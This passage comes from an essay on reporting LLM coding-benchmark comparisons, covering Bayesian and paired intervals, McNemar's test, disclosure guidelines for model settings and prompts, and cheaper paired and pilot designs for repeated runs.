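The gain on SWE-Marathon therefore lies somewhere between −3.2 and 42.3 points.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian interval for the difference between two models on a small benchmark. Their method treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the test. After S successes in n tasks, the plausible rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + n − S, which is Beta(2, 20) for the original model and Beta(6, 16) for the trained one. To get the interval, we draw many pairs of values, one from each distribution, and subtract the original model's value from the trained model's. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these differences are about −3 and 40 percentage points.

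In the same draws, the probability that the trained model is better is about 95%. The 95% interval still includes zero because it leaves out only 2.5% at each end, which is less than the 4.7% probability that the original is better. This calculation doesn't use the pairing. Bowyer and colleagues also provide a paired version, which is harder to program but can give narrower intervals.

This result cannot be significant at the 5% level under McNemar's exact paired test. In the most favourable case, the trained model solved the original's one task and four more, so the disagreements would split 4 to 0 and p would be 0.125. A p below 0.05 requires at least six disagreements, all in the same direction. A fair report would give the counts and the interval, and not call 20 points the size of the improvement.

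The approximation improves gradually as a benchmark grows, so no fixed size makes ordinary intervals safe. Bowyer and colleagues therefore advise using the better methods throughout, since they require almost no extra computation and do no worse on large benchmarks.

### Settings to disclose

Readers can't judge or repeat a comparison without knowing how the models ran. *Towards Evaluation Guidelines for Empirical Studies involving LLMs* (Wagner, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2024) started a discussion of this among software engineering researchers. The discussion led to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, by 22 contributors, which cites a check by Angermeir and colleagues of 18 papers that used OpenAI models and had published their materials. Only five had materials complete enough to run, and none of the original results could be fully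 reproduced.

The guidelines separate requirements, which mostly concern disclosure, from recommendations. For benchmark comparisons, researchers must report:

- the exact name and version of each model and, for a model with further training, the aim, data and method of that training
- every setting they chose that affects the output, such as temperature
- the date of the runs
- the design of the scaffold and the tools it gives the model
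- all prompts, and which model received which
- the version of the benchmark and any changes to it

Researchers should also report default settings, since companies can change these, and any fingerprint the service returns. For a compressed model, they should give the compression method and the number of bits. The guidelines recommend publishing complete logs, including every tool call and its result, so that readers can tell whether the model or a tool caused a failure. Researchers who choose temperature zero for repeatability should say so and acknowledge that it can affect quality.

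The date matters because providers withdraw models. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* used eight models, and the provider withdrew four of them within ten weeks of the measurements, so nobody can repeat that study as designed.

Researchers should also state which source of variation their error bars cover, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. All three items are on the author checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026). For the average of five runs, the standard deviation is more than twice the standard error.

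Anthropic's experiments with memory limits are a good reason to add limits on memory, processing power and time to the list. The most useful addition would be a file with the verdict on every task in every run, from which anyone could calculate the paired interval that is missing for Kimi on SWE-bench Pro. The file would also help clear up small inconsistencies, such as the one in Chen and colleagues' paper, where the gain on SWE-bench Verified is 5.04 points in the abstract but 4.80 in the table of significance tests.

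### When repeated runs cost too much

A second run of both models on SWE-bench Pro would have added 1,462 attempts, about a tenth of the 13,824 used in Kimi's training (108 steps with 128 attempts each). Researchers often object that repeated runs require too many resources, and Chen and colleagues ran their longest benchmarks only once for this reason. The objection is stronger for SWE-Marathon, where a single task can take up to ten hours, than for SWE-bench Pro.

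Evaluators with little money can start by saving the verdict on each task and pairing the results, which is free. In the hypothetical example, pairing narrows the interval from ± 5.0 to ± 3.3 points. An unpaired comparison would need 2.2 times as many tasks to be that precise. If even one full run is too expensive, evaluators can test both models on the same random sample of tasks, drawn in advance from all 11 projects. About 330 paired tasks would give the same precision as 731 unpaired ones, for less than half the cost.

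The next step is a small pilot. Each model attempts 100 randomly chosen tasks a second time, which adds 200 attempts, or 14% of the cost of the first full runs. The share of verdicts that change shows whether more runs are worth buying:

- If 15 of the 100 verdicts change for each model, run noise makes up about 70% of the variance of the difference. A second full run of both models would narrow the interval from ± 3.3 to about ± 2.7 points.
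- If only 3 of the 100 change, a second full run would narrow it to just ± 3.2 points, and the money would be better spent on additional tasks.

A pilot of 100 tasks gives only a rough estimate, but these two cases differ enough for it to tell them apart. The second attempts also count towards the second run if the evaluators decide to complete it.
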